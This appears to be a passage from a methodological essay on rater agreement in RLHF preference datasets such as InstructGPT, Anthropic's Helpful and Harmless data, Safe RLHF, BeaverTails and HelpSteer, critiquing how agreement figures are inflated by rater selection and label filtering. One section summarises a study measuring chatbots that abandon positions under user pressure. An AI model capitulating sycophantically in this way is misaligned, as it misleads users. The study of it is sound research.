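Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to a much wider range of requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI measured their agreement with the researchers' flags.
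- They ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI measured their agreement with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The first two parts had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, so OpenAI selected raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. Any later agreement among the raters partly reflects that choice. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it used the fourth part as a substitute for choosing a diverse team directly.

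These training raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired held-out raters from the same vendors, who did not go through the screening and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. If screening had been the main influence on agreement, the screened group should have scored higher. The 4.7-point gap is too large to be sampling error if the published intervals are right. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it. The held-out raters may have had easier comparisons, for instance between a weak model and a strong one.

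The intervals may be too narrow because, as InstructGPT notes, comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, an interval of ± 1.5 points would imply a sample of about 3,400. Fewer than 100 prompts, each with nine responses ranked by two people, could supply that many. The paper doesn't report how many prompts the figure is based on or how ties, which the interface encouraged, were treated.

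OpenAI surveyed the raters in both projects. Of the 21 respondents to the summarization survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. For InstructGPT, 19 of the roughly 40 contractors responded, of whom 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Both surveys were voluntary and anonymous, so nobody can connect the answers to the labels. The percentages also give each respondent equal weight, regardless of how much data they supplied.

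One experiment came closer to measuring whether the choice of raters mattered. OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the unseen group's choices, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for raters in the training groups, a drop of about three points. All five groups had passed the same screening, so the drop could be larger for people whom OpenAI would have rejected.

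### The percentages on alpha's scale

The shortcut 2a − 1 converts these figures to approximate alphas, assuming a large sample and two possible labels used equally often. An analyst can create that balance in rankings by randomizing the order of each pair of responses. For the summaries, the balance depends on where the interface placed them and whether raters favored a side. The table converts all the error bars to 95% intervals and includes Anthropic's figure for comparison.

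| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | 95% interval | Approximate alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization: raters with raters | 72% | not reported | 0.44 |
| Summarization: raters with researchers | 77% | 73–81% | 0.54 (0.46–0.62) |
| Summarization: researchers with researchers | 73% | 65–81% | 0.46 (0.30–0.62) |
| InstructGPT: training raters | 72.6% | 71–74% | 0.45 (0.42–0.48) |
| InstructGPT: held-out raters | 77.3% | 76–79% | 0.55 (0.52–0.57) |
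| Helpful and Harmless: researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 58–68% | 0.26 (0.15–0.37) |

All six are below .667, the level at which content analysts start to draw tentative conclusions. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless call their agreement "quite high". They compare it only with the 73 ± 4% among researchers in the summarization project, and don't mention that this error bar is one standard error while theirs are 95% intervals. The 72% among that project's raters would have been a closer comparison, and would have shown that agreement barely changed when the task widened from summaries to requests of every kind.

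The summarization percentages would probably be lower if they included comparisons on which either person was indifferent. They cover only comparisons on which both people had a preference, while the choices used to train the reward model could include some where a second person would have had none.

### Anthropic lets the crowd decide

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) took nearly the opposite approach to choosing raters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task they chose the more helpful and honest reply, and in the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The paper describes about 162,000 comparisons in total.

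Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. It did warn them in the instructions about invented facts and web links, and told them that lying is not helpful. Workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work, an error that an agreement figure would not reveal.

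Anthropic recruited experienced workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and later added workers from Upwork. At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic read these workers' conversations to judge their sophistication and variety, and did not use agreement to select them. It then assembled a group of about 30 preferred workers. Of the 28 in this group who answered a survey, 68% were white and 54% were male. Of the 115 other workers who responded, 82% were white and 47% were male.

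Because a few people labeled much of the data, a reward model could learn their particular habits. A random train-test split would not reveal this, because the same people would have labeled both parts. OpenAI's five-group experiment would reveal it, but requires knowing who labeled each example.

Anthropic's interface also recorded how strongly workers preferred a reply, and the dataset leaves out every comparison with the weakest preference the interface allowed. Anthropic had instructed workers to choose a button near the middle when two replies were equally good or bad, so many near-ties are missing. Agreement measured on the remaining comparisons will therefore tend to overstate agreement on everything the workers saw.

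### What the 63% measures

In a retrospective check, Anthropic found "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between its researchers and its crowdworkers. People often misquote this as agreement among the crowdworkers, which the paper does not report.

The paper's chart of agreement rates uses about 320 comparisons from the test set. If the 63% agreement rate comes from those comparisons, and one researcher judged each, its 95% confidence interval is ± 5.3 points. A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, so the interval would be wider if the sample included several from each conversation. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

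A 63% match between crowdworkers and researchers is compatible with very different levels of agreement among crowdworkers. If the researchers were unanimous on every comparison and 63% of crowdworkers agreed with them each time, two crowdworkers would agree with each other on only 53% of comparisons (0.63² + 0.37²). But the match would also be 63% if crowdworkers always agreed with each other and researchers picked the same reply as them in 63% of comparisons. More generally, if labels are balanced and the raters within each group are interchangeable and independent, the square of the alpha between two groups cannot exceed the product of the alphas within them. An alpha of 0.26 between groups therefore requires an alpha of at least 0.07 among crowdworkers, and sets no upper limit.

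Anthropic acknowledged that its 63% agreement was lower than the figures in OpenAI's papers. The fairest comparison is with the summarization project's estimate of 73 ± 3% agreement between raters and researchers across the whole training set. Even that comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had trained its raters to match the researchers and had left out indifferent cases.

Anthropic asked crowdworkers to review each other's conversations and rate each choice between replies. It did not rely on these agreement checks because workers who raised difficult topics often got lower scores, as the replies were harder to tell apart, and because frequent model updates changed the difficulty of the task. These are good reasons not to fire someone for low agreement, but agreement can still help describe the dataset. A developer could publish it separately for easy and difficult topics, or for each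 version of the model.

### Why the release cannot yield an alpha

Each row of the public Helpful and Harmless file pairs a chosen conversation with a rejected one. Each comparison has only one label and no rater ID. The coincidence table counts only items with at least two labels, so it would be empty for this file.

Extra labels without rater codes would solve only part of the problem. If the same comparison appeared twice with opposite labels, an outsider could not tell whether two people disagreed or one person changed their mind. Rater codes would also show how many labels each person supplied. OpenAI's summarization file includes rater codes. InstructGPT's comparisons are not public, and most had only one label, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to cost. They acknowledge that multiple labels could have identified the prompts their contractors disagreed on.

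When each comparison has only one label, a reward model's accuracy gives a rough lower limit on agreement. If a model correctly predicts 70% of held-out labels, two raters should agree on at least 58% of comparisons (0.7² + 0.3²), because with less agreement no model could reach 70% accuracy. This again assumes that raters are interchangeable. Anthropic's workers wrote the prompts as well as choosing the replies, so a model might identify a worker's writing style and predict that worker's preferences. Its accuracy could then be high even if the workers seldom agreed with each other.

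### Two groups label the data again

Outsiders cannot measure the original agreement, so two research teams had new people judge some of the same comparisons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger effort, PreferRead, which used a random sample of 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data. The team excluded the longest tenth and pairs in which both replies had fewer than three words. They recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and judge 10 comparisons. Three people judged each comparison, using instructions adapted from Anthropic's.

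The text on the screen was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over it to read. This let the researchers record what people read and in what order. They discarded the 1.9% of trials in which someone read less than a tenth of the words.

Alpha was 0.25, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.29 if the comparisons were independent. Because participants showed no bias towards the first or second reply, this alpha corresponds to about 62.5% agreement between any two of them. They matched Anthropic's original labels 59% of the time.

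The reading records suggest that carelessness was not the main cause of the low alpha. Pairs of people who disagreed read almost the same share of the words as pairs who agreed (57% and 58%). They also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word instead of 315) and went back and forth between the replies more often, which looks more like difficulty deciding than random clicking. But participants often skipped the ends of replies, especially replies they rejected, so some may have missed an error in the last paragraph.

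*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) used 720 comparisons, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The raters, 33 students on a graduate computer science course, had an hour of training. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Two students judged each comparison, and each student did the task in two formats at different times. In the rating format, they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the preference format, they chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better reply was a little or much better.

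Dsouza and Kovatchev found little difference in reliability between choosing between two replies and scoring each one, although developers often assume that choosing produces more reliable data. They converted the scores into preferences by checking which reply scored higher, then calculated a weighted kappa. It treats two raters preferring opposite replies as a more serious disagreement than one rater preferring a reply and the other giving a tie.

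| Format | Same verdict | Same verdict, or either rater had no preference | Kappa | Kappa without ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings converted to preferences | 54% | 86% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Direct preferences | 59% | 81% | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Krippendorff's alpha for the direct preferences was also 0.40. The "ambiguous" items are those on which the two students' scores were at least three points apart. In the preference format, the students chose opposite replies on these items and at least one thought the difference was large. Ambiguous items made up 13% of the comparisons in that format and about 10% of the judgments in the rating format. The increase to above 0.6 follows largely from the definition, which removes the items with the worst disagreement.

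Most items that were ambiguous in one format were not ambiguous in the other, with an overlap of only 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the item. That may be too strong. Two raters will agree half the time even on a comparison that divides people evenly, so the two lists would differ somewhat even if ambiguity depended only on the item. The students' own verdicts in the two formats also had a kappa of just 0.50, only a little higher than their agreement with another student. No student repeated the same format, so the study cannot separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

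The two re-annotations look further apart than they are because the students could answer "neither". The published shares imply that both students picked a side on about 69% of comparisons and agreed on about 72% of those. That agreement rate is almost exactly OpenAI's figure for summaries, which also excluded indifferent cases. If the students had picked at random when they had no preference, overall agreement would have been about 65.5% and alpha about 0.31. That would remove most of the gap between the students' alpha of 0.40 and PreferRead's 0.25, and sampling error could account for the rest.

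### How far new raters can stand in for the original ones

The re-annotations are good evidence of how well other people can reproduce these judgments. Two outsiders who read the released comparisons and choose the better reply, without the option of a tie, will agree somewhat under two-thirds of the time. Results were similar for crowdworkers with short instructions and students with an hour's training.

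They are much weaker evidence about Anthropic's own workers. If the original workers had been interchangeable with PreferRead's participants, the two groups would have matched about 62.5% of the time. They actually matched 59% of the time. But by the rule for alphas between groups, these figures imply only that the original workers agreed with each other on at least 56% of comparisons. The original workers could have agreed on nearly all comparisons, for reasons that the new raters did not share.

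Such a difference could arise partly because the original workers had written the prompts and knew what they wanted from a reply, while the new raters had to infer it from a transcript. Many of the original workers had also judged hundreds of comparisons and talked with Anthropic's staff on Slack, whereas PreferRead's participants judged only 10 each. The prolific workers may have developed shared standards that a new group would not reproduce from the text alone.

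Better evidence may already exist, because Anthropic's crowdworkers reviewed each other's conversations, which produced second judgments by people from the original pool. Publishing those judgments with anonymous rater codes would let outsiders calculate an alpha for at least part of the data.

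## Safe RLHF: how the wording of the question changes agreement

Careful raters can disagree because nobody has told them what "better" means. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide that for themselves. Other developers have tried narrower questions and longer instructions, which can raise agreement but also change what the labels measure.

### One question or two

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, 2023) reported that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference between chatbot responses. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

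Many of the prompts were attempts to provoke harmful answers, so helpfulness and safety often conflicted. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that answers more fully is more helpful, but the one that refuses is safer. A worker asked for one overall preference must decide which quality matters more, and workers may disagree about that.

A data-labeling firm supplied the 70 workers, chosen from about 200 candidates. All were proficient in English and had matched the researchers' answer key on at least 90% of a test. Like OpenAI, the developer therefore selected raters partly for agreeing with its researchers.

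Dai and colleagues do not define agreement or report how many comparisons any of the three percentages covers. Workers ranked three to six responses per prompt, so agreement could mean choosing the same response in each pair, giving the same full ranking, or matching the majority. The table assumes the first meaning. For choices between responses, it also assumes that both labels are equally common, which makes alpha about 2a − 1. The table includes figures from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a related dataset from the same group.

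| Question | Agreement | Approximate alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: which response is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Safe RLHF: which is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF: which is safer? | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| BeaverTails: which is more helpful? | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails: which is safer? | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails: is this response safe or unsafe? | 81.68% | 0.63 |

### Did the wording cause the difference?

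Dai and colleagues write that the labeling was otherwise the same, but they don't say whether the same workers answered both versions, or in what order. Sampling error is also hard to rule out. If each question had its own independent comparisons, distinguishing the helpfulness gap from chance would take about 320 comparisons per question, and distinguishing the safety gap would take about 740.

The BeaverTails figures are a bigger problem for the wording explanation. BeaverTails workers also judged helpfulness and safety separately, yet they agreed only about as often as Safe RLHF's workers did on the overall question. The two projects probably used the same workers, since both papers describe 70 workers chosen from about 200. Agreement on the separate questions differs between the projects by 5.6 to 6.6 points, about as much as the 4.9 to 7.4 points that Safe RLHF attributes to separating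 them.

Reward model accuracy suggests that the first-round Safe RLHF responses may simply have been easier to compare. Both papers report a helpfulness model that correctly predicted 78.13% of held-out labels. Under the usual assumptions, this accuracy is possible only if raters agree at least 66% of the time (0.7813² + 0.2187²), which fits the 69.00% but not the 62.39%. However, Ji and colleagues trained their model on a smaller BeaverTails release in which only one worker labeled each response. If the identical accuracy means both papers used those data, the 69.00% must come from additional labels that neither paper describes. The accuracy may also be inflated, because comparisons from one worker's ranking could be in both the training and test sets.

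A ranking rule may also have raised the safety agreement figure. In BeaverTails, workers ranked responses already labeled safe or unsafe, and they had to put every safe response above every unsafe one. Safe RLHF used the same method. If two workers saw the same labels, the rule would make them agree on any pair with one safe and one unsafe response. If a third of the pairs were like this, workers could guess at random on the rest and still agree about 67% of the time.

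The later *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a fair test, because 28 workers gave both overall and separate preferences on shared pairs of responses. But the published agreement rates, from 82.3% to 88.2%, are not broken down by question. They measure how often crowdworkers, quality checkers, managers, researchers and GPT-4 agreed with one another, but not how often two crowdworkers agreed. Workers also saw GPT-4's suggested safety labels and analysis before deciding, so part of any agreement could come from following the same advice.

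Separating the questions may well have raised agreement in Safe RLHF, but the study's design doesn't establish that the wording was the cause. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign workers to one of the two versions and give both groups the same pairs and equally detailed instructions.

### What a codebook for preferences contains

A codebook for preferences needs criteria, an order of priority for when they conflict, rules for ties, guidance on edge cases, and worked examples. The Peking University group published two codebooks that define "helpful" very differently.

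| Part of the codebook | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion for "helpful" | Gives users what they asked for, regardless of safety or correctness | Is accurate, informative and follows the instructions |
| Priority | A mediocre answer to the question beats a very good one that is off topic | Accuracy comes first, then information, then following instructions |
| Close calls | Choose the more persuasive, specific and credible answer | If both contain the same information, choose the shorter one |
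| Edge cases | Humor does not necessarily make an answer more helpful | Withdraw the comparison if it requires expert knowledge or is purely a matter of taste |
| Worked example | If the user wants a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan is more helpful | A refusal with an explanation and safety advice beats a bare refusal |

For the earlier question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, the long, false answer could be more helpful under the BeaverTails codebook, while the short warning would be safer. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF codebook, the short warning is more helpful because it is accurate. Two raters who each followed a different one of these codebooks perfectly would disagree about which answer is more helpful, and would still disagree if they rated the answers again a month later.

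The same thing happens without a codebook when raters bring their own definitions. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean accurate and another takes it to mean thorough, and the more accurate response is also the more thorough one in 60 of 100 comparisons. Each rater is consistent, with a within-rater alpha of 1, but they agree on only 60% of comparisons, for an alpha of 0.20. If the developer adds a rule that accuracy comes first, and both raters can judge accuracy, agreement rises to 100%. It rises because the second rater now applies the developer's preference instead of reporting their own, not because either rater has become more careful.

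Rules for edge cases can also raise agreement by removing comparisons on which people would probably disagree. PKU-SafeRLHF workers could withdraw comparisons that depended only on personal preference, such as two pieces of creative writing with no clear winner. This is reasonable for a safety dataset, but a reward model trained on the remaining comparisons learns little about taste, even if agreement is high.

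### Sparrow's separate rules

DeepMind had already divided up the rater's task for its chatbot Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", each short enough for a rater to understand on its own. A rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several responses, so DeepMind still collected overall preferences as well as judgments about single rules.

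Glaese and colleagues gave raters a tutorial and comprehension checks, but acknowledge that raters did not always agree about whether the chatbot had broken a rule. They attribute this partly to ambiguous requirements and partly to raters' lack of knowledge or context. They report no alpha or percentage agreement in their discussion of data quality.

Percentage agreement alone would be a poor measure of how consistently raters apply such rules, because violations are rare and raters would often agree by chance. Raters found that the final model broke the rule in about 8% of the conversations designed to provoke it, so even 90% agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.32. Developers who replace one broad question with many narrow ones therefore need a chance-corrected coefficient for each.

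### Revising a codebook after a failed pilot

At first, BeaverTails workers judged the safety of responses and ranked them in a single step. These workers disagreed with the researchers about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and about topics such as gun control. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks, and much of the ranking data was unusable. They then split the safety judgment into 14 categories of harm and made it a separate first step. Ji and colleagues report that agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after this change. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, although almost daily discussions of workers' questions may have contributed to the increase.

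Those quality checks cannot measure the same thing as agreement between workers. By the rule for alphas between groups, workers who independently match researchers 90% of the time must match each other at least 82% of the time, but on the rankings they agreed only 61–62% of the time. Most likely, reviewers saw each worker's answer and decided whether it was acceptable, which is much easier than reaching the same answer independently.

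*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026), a study outside preference data, followed the content-analysis procedure more closely. It examined whether chatbots give up a position when a user insists without offering new reasons. Three paid coders from outside the research team, who did not know the paper's claims, judged whether the chatbot presented a view as partial, whether it pointed out disagreement, and whether it changed position for good reasons or gave in to pressure.

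The researchers set a minimum kappa of 0.7 in advance and tried the codebook on 30 conversations that they kept out of the main study. Judgments about why the chatbot changed position reached only 0.52. They then made three changes:

- A coder who called a change "principled" had to quote the words in the chatbot's reply that justified it.
- If the reason was ambiguous, the coder had to record that the chatbot had given in.
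- A new category, "mixed-leaning-capitulation", covered borderline cases.

Coders applied the revised codebook to 198 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. The researchers calculated kappa on random samples of 60 and 30 of these, respectively, before anyone resolved disagreements.

| Judgment | Pilot kappa | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents a view as partial | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
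| Points out disagreement | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Basis for changing position | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

All six final values pass the threshold, but the new rules may not be the only reason. They applied only to the third judgment, yet kappa for the second rose by 0.13. That rise could be due to practice or, in a pilot of 30 conversations, to chance.

The second rule also creates agreement by telling unsure coders which answer to give, even though they have learned nothing more about the conversation. A preference codebook could do the same by telling raters to choose the shorter response whenever they are unsure. Alpha would rise, and the reward model would learn to give higher scores to short responses.

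Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter rules reduce the number of "principled" changes by design, so the 18.4% they report for Claude depends partly on the codebook. They also warn that requiring a quotation favors explicit, evidence-based argument, so a chatbot that defers to oral tradition or lived experience could be counted as merely giving in. They call their rates of principled change upper bounds in one place, but rules that exclude doubtful cases would make them lower bounds under a broader definition.

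They suggest scoring the same conversations under several stated standards and treating the spread in scores as information. Developers of preference data could do something similar by collecting separate labels for accuracy and thoroughness. Each question would then be narrow enough for its labels to be reproducible, and raters would not all have to rank the two qualities the same way.

### Judging someone else's codebook

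Readers need the full instructions given to workers, because a summary can mislead or leave out details. The main text of the BeaverTails paper cites accuracy as a reason for calling a response helpful, but the codebook in its appendix tells workers to ignore correctness. Someone who read only the main text would misunderstand the labels. The Safe RLHF paper describes its two guides without reproducing them, so readers cannot check what workers were told about weighing helpfulness against safety in the overall question.

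Readers also need the version history, including what changed, when, and how much workers disagreed before each change. The PKU-SafeRLHF team continuously updated its criteria for invalid questions, so workers could have kept a comparison one month and withdrawn a similar one the next. The history should also include rulings from meetings and chat rooms if workers had to follow them.

Finally, each label needs a code for the version of the instructions the rater followed. Without one, a developer who combined BeaverTails with PKU-SafeRLHF, or early and late labels from a single project, could train a reward model on contradictory definitions of "helpful" and mistake the contradiction for human disagreement. If each version also had an overlap sample, outsiders could calculate alpha for each and see whether a revision made the labels more reproducible.

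## HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3: agreement measured after disagreement is removed

Developers can also raise agreement without changing the question, by discarding labels that disagree. The chip company NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 over the project, during which NVIDIA and its data vendor, Scale AI, excluded about half of the annotations.

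### How NVIDIA filtered the labels

About 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each response separately, and a developer can turn the scores into a preference by choosing the more helpful response. The filtering worked as follows:

- Three raters scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it.
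- NVIDIA kept the three annotations that agreed most and discarded any others.
- Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation. It removed the work of raters whom it considered untrusted or who consistently disagreed with others.
- NVIDIA dropped a prompt and both its responses if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response were still more than two points apart. This removed about 10% of the samples.

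Responses received 3.41 annotations on average. If each had either three or five, about one response in five went to extra raters. Keeping three annotations for 90% of the responses would retain 79% of all annotations (0.9 × 3 / 3.41). Assuming the average covers everything the raters submitted, choosing the closest three and dropping responses with wide spreads explain only about 21 points of the 50% exclusion. Scale AI's quality checks probably removed most of the rest, but the paper doesn't report that number separately.

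### Quadratic weighted kappa

The agreement figures are quadratic weighted kappas, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales. Like alpha's interval distance, it squares the gap between two raters' scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Weighted kappa counts a gap of four points 16 times as much as a gap of one, so small disagreements lower it only slightly. The released helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27, so the average squared gap expected by chance is about 3.2 (twice the variance). Two raters who differed by one point on every response, in no consistent direction, would have a weighted kappa of about 0.69 (1 − 1/3.2), even though they never gave the same score. HelpSteer2's figures are therefore not comparable with alphas for a choice between two responses, such as the roughly 0.45 for InstructGPT's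 training raters.

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After the final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly all responses were coherent (the average score was 3.64 out of 4), which made chance agreement high.

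### Which gains came from selection

The final filter used only helpfulness scores. Agreement rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which is almost the same judgment as helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. This pattern would be expected from deleting responses whose helpfulness scores were far apart. If the remaining raters had been more careful or better instructed, agreement should have improved on all five attributes.

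The earlier rise is harder to explain. Between the initial collection and the second measurement, NVIDIA clarified its guidelines on difficult cases, such as whether coherence includes consistency with earlier turns and how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Agreement on verbosity rose by 0.194 in this period, although verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness. Clearer guidelines could have caused this, but removing raters who often disagreed with others would also raise agreement on every attribute.

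NVIDIA's accounts differ on this point. The paper includes keeping the closest three annotations among the efforts that brought helpfulness to 0.706. Wang and colleagues, in their NeurIPS slides, credit that rise to working with the vendor on how raters interpreted the guidelines, and list the removal of outlying annotations as a later step. If the slides are right, 0.706 is much closer to the agreement before filtering than the paper suggests. A separate kappa for all the annotations collected under the final guidelines would show which account is right.

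### Agreement from random guesses

For each pair of responses in a dataset, suppose five people guess at random which is better. Agreement is 50% and alpha is 0. Because there are only two options, at least three of the five must match on each pair. If the developer keeps three matching labels per pair and deletes the other two, agreement rises to 100% and alpha to 1, although the remaining labels are still random guesses.

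HelpSteer2's procedure is less extreme. Its scale has five points instead of two, and only about a fifth of the responses went to extra raters, so most had no spare annotations to discard. But selection can still create a lot of agreement. In the slides' example, five raters give scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. NVIDIA would keep three zeros, and the 4 would not affect the final score. The person who gave it may have clicked the wrong button or noticed something the others missed.

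A response with five scores always passes the final filter, however much the raters disagreed. When the scores are sorted, the lowest three and the highest three share the middle score, so their ranges add up to at most four points. At least one range must therefore be two points or less, which is close enough to pass. The responses that NVIDIA dropped must have had only three or four usable scores.

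If every score were a random whole number from 0 to 4, the first three would fall within two points of each other on 52% of responses, and those responses would pass unchanged. The other 48% would get two more scores, and the closest three of the five would always pass. No responses would be dropped, but keeping only the closest scores would raise the weighted kappa from 0 to about 0.67.

HelpSteer2's raters were not guessing, since their agreement started at 0.465 and they needed extra raters far less often than guessers would. But the calculation shows that after selection, a kappa of 0 no longer marks the level expected by chance. Comparing 0.791 with the usual thresholds is therefore misleading, because random ratings could score about 0.67 after the same selection.

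### The same labels before and after

The raters also compared the two responses directly, and NVIDIA published these labels later. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie, although raters could say that neither response was valid. These labels isolate the effect of selection better than the helpfulness scores do, because the published figures show how one set of labels changes as NVIDIA filters it.

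| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Raw preferences | 0.489 |
| Closest three per comparison, without spreads above two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without comparisons whose average rounds to 0 | 0.878 |

The data were filtered twice between the first row and the last, but the annotators' instructions did not improve. The first round dropped 10% of the comparisons, along with the outlying labels in others. The second dropped 22% of the remaining comparisons, leaving 7,118.

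The final set closely resembles the example of five people guessing. The first round keeps two labels on opposite sides only if they are −1 and 1, since any other opposing pair is more than two points apart. Three labels that mix −1 and 1 average to 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0, so the second round removes them. The retained raters therefore prefer the same response in every remaining comparison. Percent agreement on the choice is 100% by construction, and the kappa is below 1 only because the raters differ about how much better the response is.

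Rater agreement was 0.489 in the data NVIDIA collected and 0.878 after it removed the inconsistent labels. Wang and colleagues describe the 0.878 as suggesting "good reliability of our collected data", but it measures only the labels that were kept.

### Why NVIDIA did not use alpha

Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa over coefficients for more than two raters, such as Krippendorff's alpha, because there were about 1,000 raters and the same people seldom scored the same responses. This is a poor reason to avoid alpha, because its coincidence table ignores who gave each label. HelpSteer2 had at least three annotators per response, which is more than enough to calculate alpha.

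The objection applies better to Cohen's kappa. Calculating it separately for each pair among 1,000 raters would leave very few responses per pair. NVIDIA presumably pooled the pairs, but the paper does not explain how. If NVIDIA pooled them without a fixed order, the result would be practically the same as alpha with squared distances in a dataset this large. The choice of coefficient therefore probably matters much less than the choice of labels.

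A pre-filtering alpha for this design should use only the first three scores for each response. Responses that raters disagreed about received two extra scores, so including all five would give those responses too much weight and understate agreement.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA used nearly the same filters on a dataset more than four times as large. Three to five people again judged each comparison, and NVIDIA kept the three closest labels and dropped comparisons with a spread above two points. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science comparisons had relevant degrees, raters of code had worked as software engineers, and raters of comparisons in other languages were fluent in them.

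Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. Their discussion of reliability gives kappas for the whole dataset and its four subsets only after filtering, so readers can't tell how much the specialists contributed to the agreement. In the previous dataset, filtering alone raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843.

The comparison with HelpSteer2-Preference is also slightly off. HelpSteer3-Preference lists an agreement of 0.878 next to 9,125 comparisons from the earlier dataset. That count must include the comparisons whose average rounds to 0, because removing that 22% would leave 7,118. With those near-ties included, the earlier paper reports 0.843. HelpSteer3's 40,476 comparisons also include near-ties, so 0.843 is the fairer baseline.

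Much of the rise in kappa from 0.843 to 0.890 could come from a wider spread of preferences rather than closer agreement. Raters in the new dataset used the ends of the scale more, and the standard deviation of the preferences rose from 1.72 to 1.95. A wider spread increases the disagreement expected by chance, so the same average gap between raters produces a higher kappa. That change alone would raise kappa to about 0.88. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments.

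The spread also explains why kappa was lower for the multilingual subset (0.857) than for general prompts (0.896). The multilingual raters, who came from a different vendor, more often called a response only slightly better, but their retained labels were about as close together in scale points as those for general prompts.

### What good reward models show about the labels

NVIDIA's approach is defensible because people who train on HelpSteer2 use the released labels, and 0.791 accurately describes how consistent those labels are. NVIDIA also published figures for the earlier stages, which let readers see the effect of filtering. Content analysts would lead with the figure from before any disagreement was resolved, but few developers of preference data publish both. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that raters can differ because of personal preferences as well as misunderstandings, and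 they present the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

The data worked well, too. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses, on 2,985 tasks. In June 2024, NVIDIA's largest model trained on HelpSteer2 ranked first with 92.0%. A more controlled comparison trained the same Llama 3 70B model on four datasets:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
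|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant, a volunteer project | 79.1% |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | 73.9% |
| The original HelpSteer, with one rater per response | 66.1% |

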